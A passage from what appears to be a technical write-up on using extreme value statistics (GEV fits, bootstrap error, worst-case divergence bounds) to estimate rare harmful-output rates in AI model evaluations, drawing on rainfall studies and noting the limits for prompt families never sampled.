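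Adding prompts does not remove the noise in each prompt's measured elicitation probability. Morozov points out that such noise averages out in estimates of a mean but not of an extreme quantile, and gives conditions under which it becomes negligible. These conditions are mild for quantities without an upper limit, but can be stricter for those with one, such as probabilities. An evaluator may therefore need many answers per prompt to identify the riskiest prompts reliably.

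### Bias that more groups do not remove

The bootstrap measures random error, so it does not reveal a bias that affects every resample alike. Such bias can come from blocks too small for the GEV approximation or from too few maxima in each fit. In *When Climate Datasets Are Too Short*, Patel and Schneider studied the effect of too few maxima with nearly 13,000 years of simulated daily rainfall and temperature.

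One study cut annual maxima into short records and fitted a GEV distribution to each. For rainfall at about 40 degrees latitude, fits to ten maxima typically underestimated the 1,000-year level, and the middle half of the estimates spanned 28.6 mm. The span fell to 12.8 mm with 30 maxima and 6.8 mm with 100. Averaging over many ten-year records did not remove the bias, which largely disappeared only with 30 to 50 maxima per record.

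Patel and Schneider attribute the bias partly to block maxima converging slowly to the GEV limit. But every block was one year long, whatever the length of the record, so the differences between short and long records must come from the number of maxima. An evaluator should therefore avoid splitting prompts into many small families, fitting each one separately and averaging the results. Fitting the families together with a common shape uses all the maxima, but their shapes must be similar.

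They also suggest pulling estimates of the shape parameter from short records towards plausible values, or reporting results for a range of shapes. For temperature extremes, an estimate of −0.6 from 30 years of data is probably too low, and they would consider values up to −0.3.

### Worst-case bounds

The distributionally robust analysis described earlier gives an upper bound on the return level. Blanchet and Murthy applied it to 48 annual rainfall maxima from south-west England. The fitted GEV distribution gave a hundred-year level of 98.6 mm, with a 95% margin of 17.7 mm, and the worst-case bound was about 132 mm. They set the order of the Rényi divergence to α = 2 so that the worst-case shape parameter roughly matched the upper end of the interval for the fitted one. They estimated the permitted divergence from the data.

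The method can help when the tail has a sudden break. Blanchet and Murthy drew 2,000 values from a heavy-tailed distribution with 50 added to every value above 5. For most block sizes, the 95% intervals from the GEV fit were far below the true 99.9th percentile. The worst-case bound was above it at every block size. However, they chose α knowing that the distribution had a finite mean, and an evaluator of harmful outputs may not know this.

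The bound can still be too low if a family is hidden. Suppose an evaluator has recovered A's distribution exactly and uses the rainfall study's settings, with α = 2 and a permitted divergence of 0.05. The bound for a million blocks is 31.6, above the fitted 20.7 but below the true 34.5. A larger permitted divergence would raise the bound, but each further tenfold increase in the number of blocks would still add only 4.6 to it, compared with 6.9 to the true level. At α = 2, the divergence between the mixture and A's distribution is infinite, so no finite permitted divergence would include the mixture.

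The bound is even less useful when the fitted shape is negative, because none of the distributions it covers then extends above the fitted ceiling. If the evaluator in the earlier example estimated a shape of −0.1, with a ceiling of 16.9, the worst-case level could never exceed 16.9.

### Families nobody has sampled

None of these methods provides information about the tail of a family that never appears in the data. Its absence only limits how common the family can be. If 200,000 random prompts include none of its members, its share is below about 0.000015 with 95% confidence. A billion outputs could still include about 15,000 from that family. Their return level would be 28.8 if the scores were exponential with scale 3, and 96 if the scale were 10, and the test would provide no evidence for choosing between the two scales.

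A hierarchical model can produce a forecast for a new family from the spread of the known ones. But this assumes that the new family comes from the same population, and people who look for new jailbreaks are searching for exceptions.
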